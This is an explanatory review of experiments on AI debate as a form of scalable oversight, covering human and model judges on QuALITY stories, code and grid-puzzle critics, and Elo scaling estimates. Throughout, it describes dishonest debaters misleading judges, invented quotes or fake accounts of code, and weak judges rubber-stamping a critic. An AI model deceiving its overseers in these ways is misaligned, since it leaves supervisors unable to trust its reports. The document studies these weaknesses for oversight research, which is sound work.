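In the first experiment, the writers did not respond to each other's arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired fourteen freelance writers to read QuALITY texts and argue for one of two answers to each question. An argument could have up to 500 characters, plus one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

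The judges were 194 online workers. They could open the whole text for only 90 seconds, and clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the text. Each worker alternated between three conditions: the text alone, the text with excerpts, and the text with excerpts and arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had attracted most skimmers, and most careful readers had considered it the best distractor. Accuracy on these questions was 68.0% with the text alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The order was the same on the remaining questions. Judges thus benefited from seeing the excerpts that opposing writers had chosen, but adding the writers' arguments did not help them further.

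Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer answered the other, so they added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers attacked the existing arguments, and in a sample the researchers checked, about nine in ten rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to address. The judges were the best 16 of 32 freelancers in a pilot. They had up to five minutes for each judgment, again with access to the text, and could abstain.

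These judges were right 74.8% of the time with the text and excerpts alone, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. Leaving out abstentions, their final accuracy was 81% without arguments and 78% with them. The researchers then changed the payments so that abstaining paid better on average unless judges were at least 75% sure. Under this scheme, judges answered wrongly 13.7% of the time without arguments and 13.3% with them. The arguments had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under either payment scheme.

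| | One-turn study (2022) | Two-turn study (2022) | New York experiment (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to 5 minutes per judgment | Only what the debaters quoted |
| Speeches per side | 1 | 2 | As many as the judge wanted, 2.7 on average |
| Judge could ask questions | No | No | Yes |
| Comparison condition | Story and excerpts, no arguments | Story and excerpts, no arguments | One consultant |
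| Accuracy in comparison condition | 73.3% | 74.8% | 74% |
| Accuracy with debate | 71.7% | 72.2% | 84% |

The accuracies in different columns are not directly comparable, because the studies selected questions and handled abstentions differently. Debate made a difference only in the last column. Michael and colleagues suggest this was because their debates were longer and their judges could ask questions but could not look at the story.

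The argument about length is partly about incentives. In the 2022 studies, the writers knew that the exchange would end after one or two turns, so the last false claim might go unanswered. In New York the judge could always ask for another round, which may have deterred lying. Experiments with language models give little support to the idea that length itself matters. A second turn did not help the AI judge used by Arnesen and colleagues. Khan and colleagues let models debate for up to six rounds, and their AI judges were most accurate after one or two. These results don't rule out the effect on incentives, since the models had no choice about when a debate ended. But Khan and colleagues also had people judge debates between models with a fixed length of three rounds. Those judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people with no help, so debate can help without an open-ended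 format.

The same experiment casts doubt on the importance of questions from the judge. Some human judges could question the debaters after each round, while others only read a finished transcript. The two groups were equally accurate, which surprised the researchers because questions should let a judge steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear. Human debaters may make better use of questions than the models did, as in the Pashkov debate, where the answer to one question settled the matter. Questions may well have contributed to the human result, but they do not seem to be necessary.

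The judge's access to the story is the most plausible of the three explanations. A judge who can open the text does not have to trust either side. Of the 91 workers who completed a survey after the one-turn study, 21 said they had decided to ignore the arguments, some of them after being misled. The timings also suggest that many workers paid the arguments little attention. The median judgment took 54 seconds with excerpts alone and 57 seconds with excerpts and arguments. Reading two arguments of the maximum length properly takes about 40 seconds, so workers must have rushed through them or spent less time on the story. Haste cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the judges in the two-turn study had five minutes and gained nothing either.

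The choice of questions may also have contributed. Parrish and colleagues reviewed a sample of their material and found some questions that called for interpretation, such as what the mood of a story was. Both answers to such a question could be defensible, with one only somewhat better, and the researchers suspected that this made debate especially difficult. The New York questions probably included fewer of these, because every careful reader had answered them correctly.

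The results may also be less contradictory than they look, because the experiments tested different things. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts from both sides and can skim the text, whereas the 2023 experiment tested whether a second debater helps a judge who would otherwise hear only one side. Perhaps the opponent in New York helped mainly by showing the judge lines that a dishonest consultant would have left out. This would fit the one-turn study, where excerpts improved accuracy and arguments did not.

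Which design is closer to real supervision depends on the task. Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story completely better simulates systems that know much more than the judge, and this seems right for material that nobody could usefully skim. But people who check an AI system's work can often open the source, run a search or read a few pages. The 2022 results suggest that these people may benefit when two opposing systems point them to the relevant passages, but may benefit little from what the systems say about those passages.

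### What verified quotes contribute

Khan and colleagues tested more directly how much quotes contributed by removing parts of the debate. GPT-4-Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, served as both debater and judge. The debater wrote sixteen versions of each speech, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Debaters could only quote from the story in one variant, only argue in their own words in another, and do both in a third. The judge was most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, and the same was true of consultancy. The researchers still kept both quotes and arguments in their main experiments, because this was more natural for human judges and closer to how people use language models.

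Their explanation is that free text mainly helps the dishonest side. A dishonest debater who can only quote the story has to find lines that happen to suggest the wrong answer, and the story may contain few. Writing prose as well lets the debater explain away inconvenient lines and make weak ones sound important. Because the judge in this test was a language model, the result may not carry over fully to people. But it agrees with the one-turn study, in which human judges were slightly less accurate when they read arguments in addition to excerpts. People also seem to give quotes a lot of weight. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey for Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes.

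Khan and colleagues warn that their results hold only where debaters can present verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a story in which that answer is correct. In the Pashkov debate, the dishonest debater could have denied that anyone planted an invoice and invented a quotation to support the denial. Each debater would then have accused the other of lying, and the judge, unable to see the real story, would have had no basis for choosing between two coherent accounts. If refuting a lie was easier than telling one in these experiments, that was at least partly because the software provided evidence that neither side could fake.

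In the version of the check used by Khan and colleagues, a program looks for an exact match for each quote in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels each quote as verified or unverified, and the judge's instructions say to trust only the verified ones. AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotes anyway.

A quotation can match the story's text without supporting the debater's conclusion. One question in the 2022 studies was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured a group of people. The correct answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. The writer with the wrong answer argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The other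 writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

No quotation can prove that something is missing from a text, so the judge can only infer it from what the opposing debater fails to quote. If the story mentioned bounty hunters, the debater who needed them would have quoted the passage. A consultant's claim that the story never mentions them would count for much less, because nobody has a reason to prove the consultant wrong.

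Quotes also have weaknesses as evidence. In the one-turn study, each additional excerpt supporting an answer made workers about four percentage points more likely to choose it, so a debater can gain by quoting more lines or better ones. Some true answers are also hard to support with any particular line. Khan and colleagues found this difficulty in 26% of the debates that their human judges had decided wrongly.

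Other subjects would need their own equivalent of the verified quote. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. Michael and colleagues mention links to web sources, programs that the judge can run and, for unsettled scientific questions, real experiments. Such evidence would often close an information gap, but whether it helps with an ability gap depends on how directly it answers the question. Someone who cannot read code can run a program and see whether it crashes. But even if every measurement in the engineers' dispute were certified, the council member would not know whether the formula applies to her bridge.

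## Debate when the judge sees everything but understands less

In the dispute over the swaying bridge, the council member has every document and still cannot tell which engineer is right. Researchers can recreate her position by showing the whole problem to a judge that is worse at solving such problems than the debaters are. Debate should still help this judge if it improves judgment, but most of the benefit should disappear if debate mainly delivers evidence, because the judge already has it.

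### Weaker models judging stronger ones

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, using 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Three datasets came with an article that only the debaters could read, as in New York. Five had no article and covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, graduate-level science and a mix of academic subjects. The ninth combined text with images. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, served as debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Gemma 7B.

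Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of question. Debate also beat direct answering when there was a hidden article, except with Gemma 7B as judge. Without a hidden article, the comparison with direct answering depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than alone. The researchers think it was too weak to learn much from one.
- GPT-3.5 did better with a debate (p = 0.037).
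- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on the text questions and about the same on the image questions. It was as capable as the debaters, so these results say little about supervising a stronger system.

The fairest test comes from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Kenton and colleagues conclude from their results that debate helped slightly or not at all. The one statistically significant gain is also weak evidence, because a p-value of 0.037 is not surprising among several comparisons.

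The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, which ask whether a conclusion follows from a list of simple statements. In eleven of these, the judge had made a logical error, often failing to recognize that the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. In the wrongly judged New York debates, by contrast, the most common problem was the honest debater's poor use of the evidence.

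More persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy on questions with a hidden article, but there was no clear trend on the other text questions, where the judge could see everything. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on what debaters say when they can't see the information themselves. They also suggest that the results may be weak because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to judge debates. Some training in judging might reveal a benefit that these experiments missed.

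### What happens to a model's own mistakes

In all these comparisons, the researchers assigned the sides. In practice, a model would normally argue for its own answer. The supervisor then has to notice when that answer is wrong, or training will reinforce the model's mistakes.

Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for its own preferred answer, and open debate, in which one debater does so and the other has to oppose it. They asked the model each question directly, then selected the sessions they had already run in which its assigned side matched its answer. The model's preferred answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

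In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the consultant's right and wrong answers. In open debate, they accepted right answers somewhat less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Overall accuracy can hide this advantage. Suppose a model is right on 84 of 100 questions. A judge who always agrees with it is right 84% of the time but approves all 16 wrong answers. Now suppose an opponent's objections lead the judge to approve 80% of the right answers and only half of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy falls to about 75%, but the judge now approves right answers 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones. That approval rewards the model for being right, whereas constant agreement rewards every answer equally.

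On questions with a hidden article, open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than debate. On the other questions, the best judge did about equally well with both methods, while weaker judges did better with open consultancy. Debate may therefore be more useful for training than for getting the most right answers out of a model that is usually right. Debate loses some accuracy because the opponent must object even to a correct answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest letting both debaters choose their answers freely, so that they can agree.

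### People who could not program

The New York group also tried to create an ability gap with human judges. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024), by David Rein, who co-wrote the paper on the 2023 experiment, describes two small pilots. Five people with no programming experience saw a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was correct. One function counted the sentences in a text that begin with the word "I". The input was "Hello world", and the possible outputs were 0 and 1. Language models argued for the answers, and the judges could use a search engine.

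Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies, all on the same four questions. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo argued about fairly easy functions, and judges were right in eight debates and all ten consultancies. In the second, Claude 3 Opus argued about harder functions, and judges were right in eight debates and nine consultancies. Across both pilots, judges were right in 19 of 20 consultancies and 16 of 20 debates, a difference of only three verdicts.

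The judges did so well in consultancies because the dishonest consultants argued very badly. When asked to justify the answer 1 for "Hello world", the model appealed to an "abstract evaluative condition" in the function. A consultant in the second pilot claimed that 14 is less than 5. The gap in ability was also smaller than intended, since one judge worked through a function step by step without relying on either side.

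The team tried to make the dishonest model lie better by giving it a doctored record of what the program did at each step, but this helped little. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct answer. It refused less often on harder questions, but the honest debater also made more mistakes on them. The team dropped the project for these reasons.

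Rein does not consider this a negative result for debate, because if judges are almost always right with a single, often dishonest adviser, the experiment has not created the problem that debate is meant to solve. That seems right, but it also means the pilots provide no evidence that debate can close an ability gap. They do suggest that an independent check would be important. The judges rarely searched the web, and when they did, they sometimes typed in only the name of a variable. Rein points out that a competent liar could have invented a consistent but false account of how Python works, just as a debater could invent a passage if quotes were not verified.

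### A critic who may agree

The most detailed evidence comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In its debates, one model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, examines the solution and says whether it is correct. Both then make two more speeches, and a weaker model judges the solution. The judge sees the problem and the full solution throughout. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. No model has to argue for an answer it considers wrong in either condition.

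The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Tests or answer keys showed whether each solution was right.

They measured the judge's performance by macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of solutions given that label that deserved it, and *R* is the share of solutions deserving the label that received it. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. It penalizes judges who approve everything. For example, a judge that always agreed with a proposer who was right 60.8% of the time would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

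The scores below come from Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a post about the same project. The solve rates show how often each model could solve the problems itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 62.5%, 12.5% | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
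| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Grids | 60.5%, 28.8% | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |

In the first three pairings, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points. It also beat showing the judge the solution without any arguments, which is a clearer benefit over no help than Kenton and colleagues found. In the other two pairings, the researchers detected no difference between debate and consultancy, though they could rule out only gains of more than about three to five points.

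Most of the improvement came from rejecting bad solutions. With Gemini, wrong approvals fell from 18.3% of all verdicts in consultancy to 8.3% in debate. With Opus they fell from 27.7% to 18.5%, and with the larger Qwen pair from 16.0% to 8.7%. Wrong rejections hardly changed. The grid puzzles also show why one-sided explanations are risky. When the proposer explained its solution, Opus 4.5 was more likely to approve it, whether or not it was correct. Wrong rejections fell from 21.0% to 2.5% of verdicts, but wrong approvals rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

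Three of the five pairings benefited, and two conditions separated them from the other two. One was that the critic had to be better at recognizing correct solutions than the judge was when the judge saw only the solution. The critic had no such advantage in the two pairings without a gain. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that alone was not enough.

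The other condition was that the judge had to check what the critic said. The researchers had Claude Opus label a sample of transcripts for whether the judge had done any checking of its own. The judges that benefited had checked in at least 91% of their correct debate verdicts. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts. For the smallest Qwen judge, the figures were 67% and 53%. Instead of checking, these two judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion. No person verified the labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be a sampling accident.

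In one programming problem, the judge found an error by checking the critic's claim. The task was to build a tree of *n* connected points whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected totals below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples from the problem and one trivial case, then approved the program. In the debate, the critic gave the correct minimum. The judge worked it out again, tried a tree of three points, whose branch sizes add up to at least 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and found that the program accepted an impossible total.

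In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence. As in the logic puzzles used by Kenton and colleagues, a correct objection was not enough to lead the judge to the right answer.

Critics sometimes made false objections as well. They rejected a correct grid in less than 2% of debates, but a correct program in 3% to 11%. The researchers think this is because an invented account of what a program does can look plausible to someone who isn't running it, whereas several worked examples limit what anyone can say about a grid. This suggests that debate is least reliable when claims are hardest to check, which is when a judge most needs help.

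### How much the judge contributed

The critic's opening assessment produced almost all of the benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the solution and this assessment agreed with the verdicts of judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, and their scores did not differ significantly. The researchers note that the later speeches might still be useful in training, which they did not test.

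The judges' scores in these pairings were also within three points of the critic's own, so a supervisor could have done about as well by asking the critic whether the solution was correct and ignoring the judge. As further support, the researchers gave the larger Qwen pair's transcripts to a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, and also tried both judges with simpler instructions. Across the four combinations, consultancy scores varied from 0.692 to 0.820, while debate scores stayed between 0.833 and 0.847. Debate's gain over consultancy ranged from 2 to 14 points, and the smallest gain was not statistically significant.

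Part of the original gain came from the instructions, which told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and construct its own test. When there was no critic, these instructions led the weaker judge to reject too many correct programs. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's advantage fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. The researchers consider the lower figure the more robust estimate for this pairing.

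Elasky and colleagues later found that the weaker judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic was wrong more often on hard problems, so its influence does not explain the whole difference. Still, the researchers conclude that much of what the judge does is probably "rubber stamping". The high rates of checking are compatible with this because they cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct. A judge can work through an example and still miss the critic's mistake.

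In a comment on the post, Julian Michael objected that the experiment was more like a "scaffolded grader", a grading system with extra steps, than adversarial debate. The critic's instructions described a collaborative review in which both sides could win if a correct solution was approved. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can benefit from a more capable and cooperative reviewer, but not that the judge could resist a reviewer that was trying to mislead it.

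Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favor debate, because judges who use both labels evenly score higher on it even if they are guessing. The researchers responded by reporting ordinary accuracy, which was 7.6, 10.8 and 10.9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy in the three successful pairings. They also calculated Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions approved plus the share of incorrect ones rejected, minus one, and is zero for any judge who guesses. Debate had a significant benefit on this measure too. Macro-F1 made debate's gains look larger, but it did not account for all of them.

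It is less certain whether the two conditions would predict success elsewhere. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. Neither condition was met in either unsuccessful pairing, so nobody can tell whether one would have been enough. The grid puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the programming problems, which makes the explanation difficult to separate from differences in general ability. In an earlier report from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako used weaker pairs of models on similar tasks and found no meaningful benefit from debate. That finding would fit the idea that debate requires a minimum level of ability, but it cannot count as an independent test of the hypothesis because it was one of the results that led to it.

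The later post added three pairings on competition mathematics, and debate beat consultancy significantly in two of them. One of these gains is misleading, because debate did no better than showing the judge the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 with only the solution, 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, so debate only avoided the harm done by consultancy's one-sided defense.

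### Wider gaps and weaker judges

If debate is to help supervise systems far more capable than people, it has to keep working as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with models of many different strengths. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A supervisor with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

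1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

so a supervisor rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Each model received separate ratings as a judge and as a debater, which the researchers compared with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

In debates about common misconceptions, with no hidden text, more capable models were better judges, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. A similar pattern appeared on logic puzzles and QuALITY stories, but not on a fourth dataset. The researchers consider it promising that judges improve and debaters do not become harder to judge. But each dataset contributed only 20 questions, and better judging by more capable models does not by itself help a supervisor who remains weak.

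Their estimate for a weak supervisor is much less encouraging. They considered a chain in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises the next. Even with the best number of steps, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the final system was 400 points ahead of the first supervisor. That is less than two percentage points above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. Success rates in their three other supervision games were lower, between 9% and 14%, but random play almost never succeeds in those games. The estimate for debate also requires extrapolation, since the general ratings of the models in the experiment spanned only 274 points.

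Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that weak judges should not have to decide such contests. They propose that the two models instead try to settle their disagreement, as people do in mediation. Each model gives an answer and its reasons. The models then identify the crux, the claim or step on which their disagreement depends, and each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. This continues for up to five turns, after which the judge reads the discussion.

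The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one of them was right. The judges were two much weaker models, and nothing was hidden from them. The table averages the results over both judges, two pairs of strong models and three datasets. The last two rows are baselines that don't involve judging the arguments.

| What the judge received, or rule for choosing | Accuracy |
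|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |
| Random choice between the models' two answers | 50% |
| Always following the pair's more accurate model | 64.6% |

Judges did much better with debate than with no help because the models had narrowed the options to two, one of which was right. The judges did no better than chance at choosing between those two. Separate advice from the models helped more than debate did, so arguing with each other seems to have made the models less helpful to these judges.

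The collaborative discussion did better in ten of twelve combinations of judge, models and dataset, but hardly because the judge understood more. The models ended in agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 such cases. Jiang and colleagues express the resulting accuracy approximately as

*A* ≈ *P*(both right) + *q* × *P*(still disagree)

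where *q* is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two conflicting answers. If the models almost always agree, *q* barely matters, and the judge is right about as often as the models talk each other into the right answer.

Collaborative discussion could be a sensible way to use two honest models. Its advantage over debate was greatest for the weakest judges, and somewhat stronger judges did slightly better with debate. The models can also agree on a wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap. The researchers assume that both models are trying in good faith to find the truth, and they say a dishonest model would defeat either method. But debate was meant for systems that people do not yet have reason to trust. It at least gives a debater a reason to keep objecting, whereas a dishonest model in a collaborative discussion could persuade the only critic before the judge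 decides.

### Evidence or judgment

These experiments suggest that most of the benefit in hidden-passage debates came from giving judges evidence. In New York, debate raised accuracy to about 34 points above guessing. Debate produced no comparable gain when Kenton and colleagues let judges see everything. In the 2022 studies, where people could skim the story, excerpts helped but arguments did not. Kenton and colleagues suspect that verified quotes, rather than the arguments, account for most of the gain on QuALITY, and they doubt that real supervisors would have a tool for verifying quotes.

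Debate's advantage over consultancy, ten points in the New York result, does seem to extend beyond hidden texts, since debate also beat consultancy when the judge could see everything. But an opponent can produce this advantage just by limiting the damage done by a bad adviser. A judge who already has the evidence can avoid much of that damage by ignoring the adviser, as the gpt-oss judge's mathematics scores show.

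The programming and grid experiments are the best support for the claim that debate can do more than deliver evidence to the judge, but even their most convincing successes resemble that. The judge had not shown the ability to find the smallest possible total for a tree, but it could check that total on three points. The critic turned an ability gap into an information gap by finding something the judge could test. A counterexample to a program, like a quotation from a hidden story, gives the judge something to check.

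No experiment has given the same judges the same questions with and without the text and compared how much debate helped. Evidence from people is especially scarce. It comes mainly from the abandoned pilots and from Carro and colleagues, who also hid no text. For now, the New York result is a reasonable model of experts who can use their knowledge to produce something a layperson can check. It gives much less reason to expect success when two physicists disagree about whether an equation applies and the layperson cannot test either claim.

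## Skilled people and language models as debaters

A judge can only use the evidence and arguments that the debaters provide, so it matters who the debaters are. The third step of the inference assumes that the New York students argued about as well as a capable AI system would, for both right and wrong answers. Michael and colleagues ran the first test of this assumption themselves, in sessions where GPT-4 replaced the students as debater or consultant and people still judged.

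### GPT-4 in the students' seats

GPT-4 received the whole story, the rules, two transcripts of human sessions as examples and an instruction never to concede its answer. Judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference to accuracy. Neither format made judges much more confident in the correct answer. They scored an average of −1.20 in debates and −1.16 in consultancies, worse than the −1 they would have scored by giving each answer a 50% chance at the start.

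In consultancies with GPT-4, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. The pattern was reversed with student consultants. Judges were right 60% of the time when the student defended the wrong answer and about 88% of the time when the student defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie exposes the consultant, while a judge who catches no lie may remain doubtful. Participants also learned to provoke such mistakes. One tip from their feedback sessions was to ask the model to summarize the full story, because its training might lead it to reveal the correct answer.

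GPT-4 was not a good advocate for the truth either. Its debates gave the judge an average of 127 characters of newly quoted text per round, compared with 362 in the students' debates. About 35% of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for the students. On a five-point scale, judges gave GPT-4 1.6 and the students 2.5 for how well they answered the other debater's arguments.

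The students were therefore a poor model of this AI debater. But Michael and colleagues meant them to represent later, more powerful systems, so this mismatch matters less than how debate changes as the debaters improve.

### The claim about skill

Michael and colleagues treat GPT-4 as the less skilled debater and the students as the more skilled. Accuracy was higher with the students than with GPT-4 in debate (84% versus 78%) but lower in consultancy (74% versus 80%). They take this, together with their analysis of the errors, as evidence that skill makes debate more reliable and consultancy less so. If they are right, debate will become more useful as AI systems improve, which is what scalable oversight requires.

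The samples are too small to establish either trend. A rough calculation from the published percentages gives a 95% interval of −4 to 17 points for the rise in debate and −6 to 19 points for the fall in consultancy. The claim concerns the two changes together, which take debate from two points behind consultancy to ten points ahead, a shift with a p-value of about 0.13. When the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, neither kind of GPT-4 session differed significantly from the students' debates.

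GPT-4 and the students differed in more than skill. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain why it was so bad at lying. If so, judges may have done worse with student consultants because the students had no such training, rather than because they argued better. A very able model with this training might be easier to catch than a mediocre one without it. GPT-4 also quoted sparingly, which could explain its weaker debates. The judges had less practice with it too, since the AI sessions began five months after the first human ones. A convincing test of skill would compare several debaters who differ in little else.

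### Stronger models on the same kind of question

Khan and colleagues came much closer to that test, using language models to debate the same kind of story question. Their main debater was GPT-4-Turbo, again using the most persuasive of sixteen drafts for each speech. Debaters could write up to 150 words per speech and consultants up to 300. The researchers chose the 21 human judges from 30 online workers, selecting those who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their verdicts well.

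| Debaters and consultants | Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 76% | 54% |

With human judges, debate had the same ten-point advantage as in the students' sessions. The difference was statistically significant both for judges who only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and for those who could ask questions (p = 0.048). The model judge was less accurate than the human judges, but adding an opponent improved its accuracy more than theirs. It was right 48% of the time without help, and a single consultant raised that by only six points.

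The AI debaters also failed in much the same ways as the students. The researchers read all 161 sessions that human judges had decided wrongly. The honest debater had chosen its quotes badly in 67% of the mistaken debate verdicts; in New York, the honest side had used the evidence poorly in 46% of them. The judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 74% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, compared with 52% in New York. On this kind of question, students and GPT-4-Turbo seem to have been fairly similar debaters, at least in their effect on a human judge.

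These experiments also make GPT-4's 78% in New York harder to interpret. Khan and colleagues' first pilot used a similar version of GPT-4 and did not select among drafts. In that pilot and the later experiments with GPT-4 models, people who read finished debates were right 86% to 92% of the time, and debate beat consultancy in every experiment that included both. The questions, instructions and judges all differed from those in New York, so it is unclear which of them mattered. But if a similar model can do much better in another setting, the New York score is a weak measure of GPT-4's skill.

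### Whether persuasion favors the truth

To study skill more systematically, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between twenty debaters. They built the debaters from four language models, varying how many drafts each speech was chosen from and whether the debater revised it after criticism. Each debater faced four others of similar strength and argued both sides of 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. They then calculated Elo ratings, which Engels and colleagues also used. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time, rising to 76% at 200 points and 85% at 300.

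Each debater received an overall rating, a rating for when it had the right answer and a rating for when it had the wrong one. The last two matter most for supervision because, when a model debates a copy of itself, the gap between these ratings predicts how often the honest copy wins, which is the judge's accuracy. The students' 84% accuracy would correspond to a gap of nearly 290 points.

A higher overall rating does not guarantee a larger gap. The table shows three ways a hypothetical debater could become 100 points more persuasive on average.

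| | Rating with right answer | Rating with wrong answer | Gap | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before improving | 50 | −50 | 100 | 64% |
| Honest arguments improve more | 200 | 0 | 200 | 76% |
| Both improve equally | 150 | 50 | 100 | 64% |
| Dishonest arguments improve more | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50% |

Khan and colleagues found the pattern in the second row. Debaters with higher overall ratings had larger gaps between their honest and dishonest ratings. When the researchers had copies of each debater debate 400 other questions, the judge was more accurate with the more persuasive debaters. The trend also appeared with two other models as judges.

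The method did not guarantee this, because the model that selected the drafts could not see the story and was not told which answer was right. A plausible explanation is that more persuasive debaters used longer genuine quotes, while weaker ones more often made quotes up. Someone defending the right answer usually has more genuine material to quote.

In consultancy, by contrast, the same kind of selection made consultants more persuasive but the judge less accurate, because their dishonest arguments improved more than their honest ones. The researchers suspect that the models were already good at defending right answers and had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. These results are better evidence for the claim about skill than the comparison of students with GPT-4, since all the debaters were language models and many differed only in how they selected or revised their speeches.

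The evidence from human judges is weaker. In a separate experiment, people judged debates by two lower-rated debaters, one based on Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and the other on GPT-3.5 (rated −60). The judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, which is consistent with the claim. But the two debaters produced very similar results, even though their ratings were much further apart than those of the Claude debater and GPT-4-Turbo (rated 141). The ratings came from model judges, and people evidently find different things persuasive.

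The tournament also covered a limited range of skill. Picking the best of sixteen drafts can only find arguments that the model might have written anyway, and the gains leveled off when GPT-4-Turbo wrote thirty-two. All the models had some training in honesty, and those defending the wrong answer often conceded, so the researchers repeatedly revised their instructions to prevent this. They point out that if dishonest debaters always gave up, the judge would always be right but the result would be useless. On several other datasets they could not get models to defend wrong answers convincingly, which was one of their reasons for choosing QuALITY.

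### How far the trend extends

When the paper came out, a commenter in an online discussion objected that its abstract made a narrow result sound general. The abstract said that debate consistently helped people and models answer questions, without specifying that the result came from one dataset, where the debaters could read a text and the judge could not. The commenter also asked for more openness about failures on other tasks. One author agreed that the abstract needed qualifying, and it now names the dataset. The author also pointed to an appendix on the failures, but considered them weak evidence because the team had spent only a few weeks on those tasks and had not trained any models to debate.

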